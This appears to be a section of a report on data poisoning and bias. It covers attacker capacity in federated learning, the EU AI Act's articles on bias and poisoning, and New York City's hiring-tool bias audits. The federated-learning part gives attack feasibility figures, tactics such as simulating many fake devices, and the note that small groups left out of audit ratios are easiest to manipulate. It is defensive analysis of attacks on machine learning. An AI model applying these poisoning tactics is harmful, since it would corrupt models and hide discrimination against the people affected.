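### How many participants an attacker could control

In federated learning, the experiments described earlier typically let the attacker control one or two participants in ten. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) consider that share far too high for systems that train on people's phones. Drawing on surveys and discussions with experts, they estimate that an attacker could corrupt the data on at most about 0.1% of devices, or take control of the updates from 0.01%. Earlier work on attacks that lower accuracy had assumed 20% to 50%. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so even 0.01% means 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million to buy at the paper's price of $25 per device.

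The table shows the accuracy of models trained by plain averaging when the attacker stays within these limits. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters, CIFAR-10 contains small images, and Purchase contains shopping records.

| Data | No attack | Data corrupted on 0.1% of devices | Updates controlled on 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
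| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Attackers controlling one device in 10,000 lowered the accuracy of plain averaging by 9 or 10 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with Shejwalkar and colleagues' conclusion that even this method is highly robust. They make a stronger case for simple defences, such as limiting the size of each update. With these defences, attackers controlling 1% of devices usually lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point.

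Their attacks were meant to lower accuracy for everyone, so the results provide little evidence about fairness. A small fall in overall accuracy can hide serious harm to a small group.

Later papers dispute how widely the low percentages apply. In *Fake or Compromised?* (2024), Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, one of whom also worked on the earlier paper, point out that an attacker can simulate many phones on a single computer. They accept that apps like Google's keyboard can keep such fakes out, but consider it plausible that fakes could exceed 10% of participants in apps built on less protected platforms. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024), 240 fake participants joined 1,200 genuine ones. Error rates rose by 16 to 91 percentage points across five data sets and nine training methods, although the attacker knew neither the defence nor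 anyone's data. *XFED* (2026) still estimates that a successful attack typically needs control of around 20% of participants, and notes that identity checks limit the use of fakes.

The low percentages don't apply to a group of ten banks, where one dishonest member makes up 10% of the group. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider an attack from within such a group unlikely because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. These safeguards make a break-in less likely, but a bank that wants a biased model can manipulate it without one. None of these papers provides evidence on how often business incentives would give an organisation that motive.

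### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act covers bias and data poisoning in separate articles, which apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used for hiring or credit assessment. Article 10 requires developers to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. Article 15 requires systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their behaviour. It also requires developers to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

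Neither article sets a maximum fairness gap or a corruption rate that a system must withstand. Neither expressly requires a developer to check that a debiasing method still works on poisoned data. It is unclear whether a broker with permission to supply records would count as an unauthorised third party.

These duties are not yet in force. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 moved the starting date for hiring, credit and other stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2028. The same amendment widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That could help companies collect the protected attributes they need to measure a gap.

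### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City has allowed employers to use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the results are public. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The auditor then divides each rate by the rate for the most-selected category, but the law sets no minimum for the resulting ratio.

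The data normally come from employers that use the tool, but the auditor may use test data if they have too few records. Records of real decisions are more useful than held-out training data in one respect, because false training records can't hide a difference in how often the tool selects real applicants. But an audit of selection rates can't show whether equally qualified people had equal chances, and a dishonest employer could choose which records to hand over. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules don't specify how auditors get access to the tool or what evidence they should collect. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) lists data reliability among the problems in building software for these audits.

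The rules also let auditors leave a category out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, though they must still publish its selection rate. An attacker can change the measured rates of such small groups most easily.

Employers decide for themselves whether New York City's Local Law 144 covers them, and they published only 19 audits in the law's first six months, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection agency had found one possible violation among 32 companies. The Comptroller's auditors found 17 among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The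 agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Even with better compliance, the audits would still be designed to measure bias, not to establish whether someone caused it deliberately.
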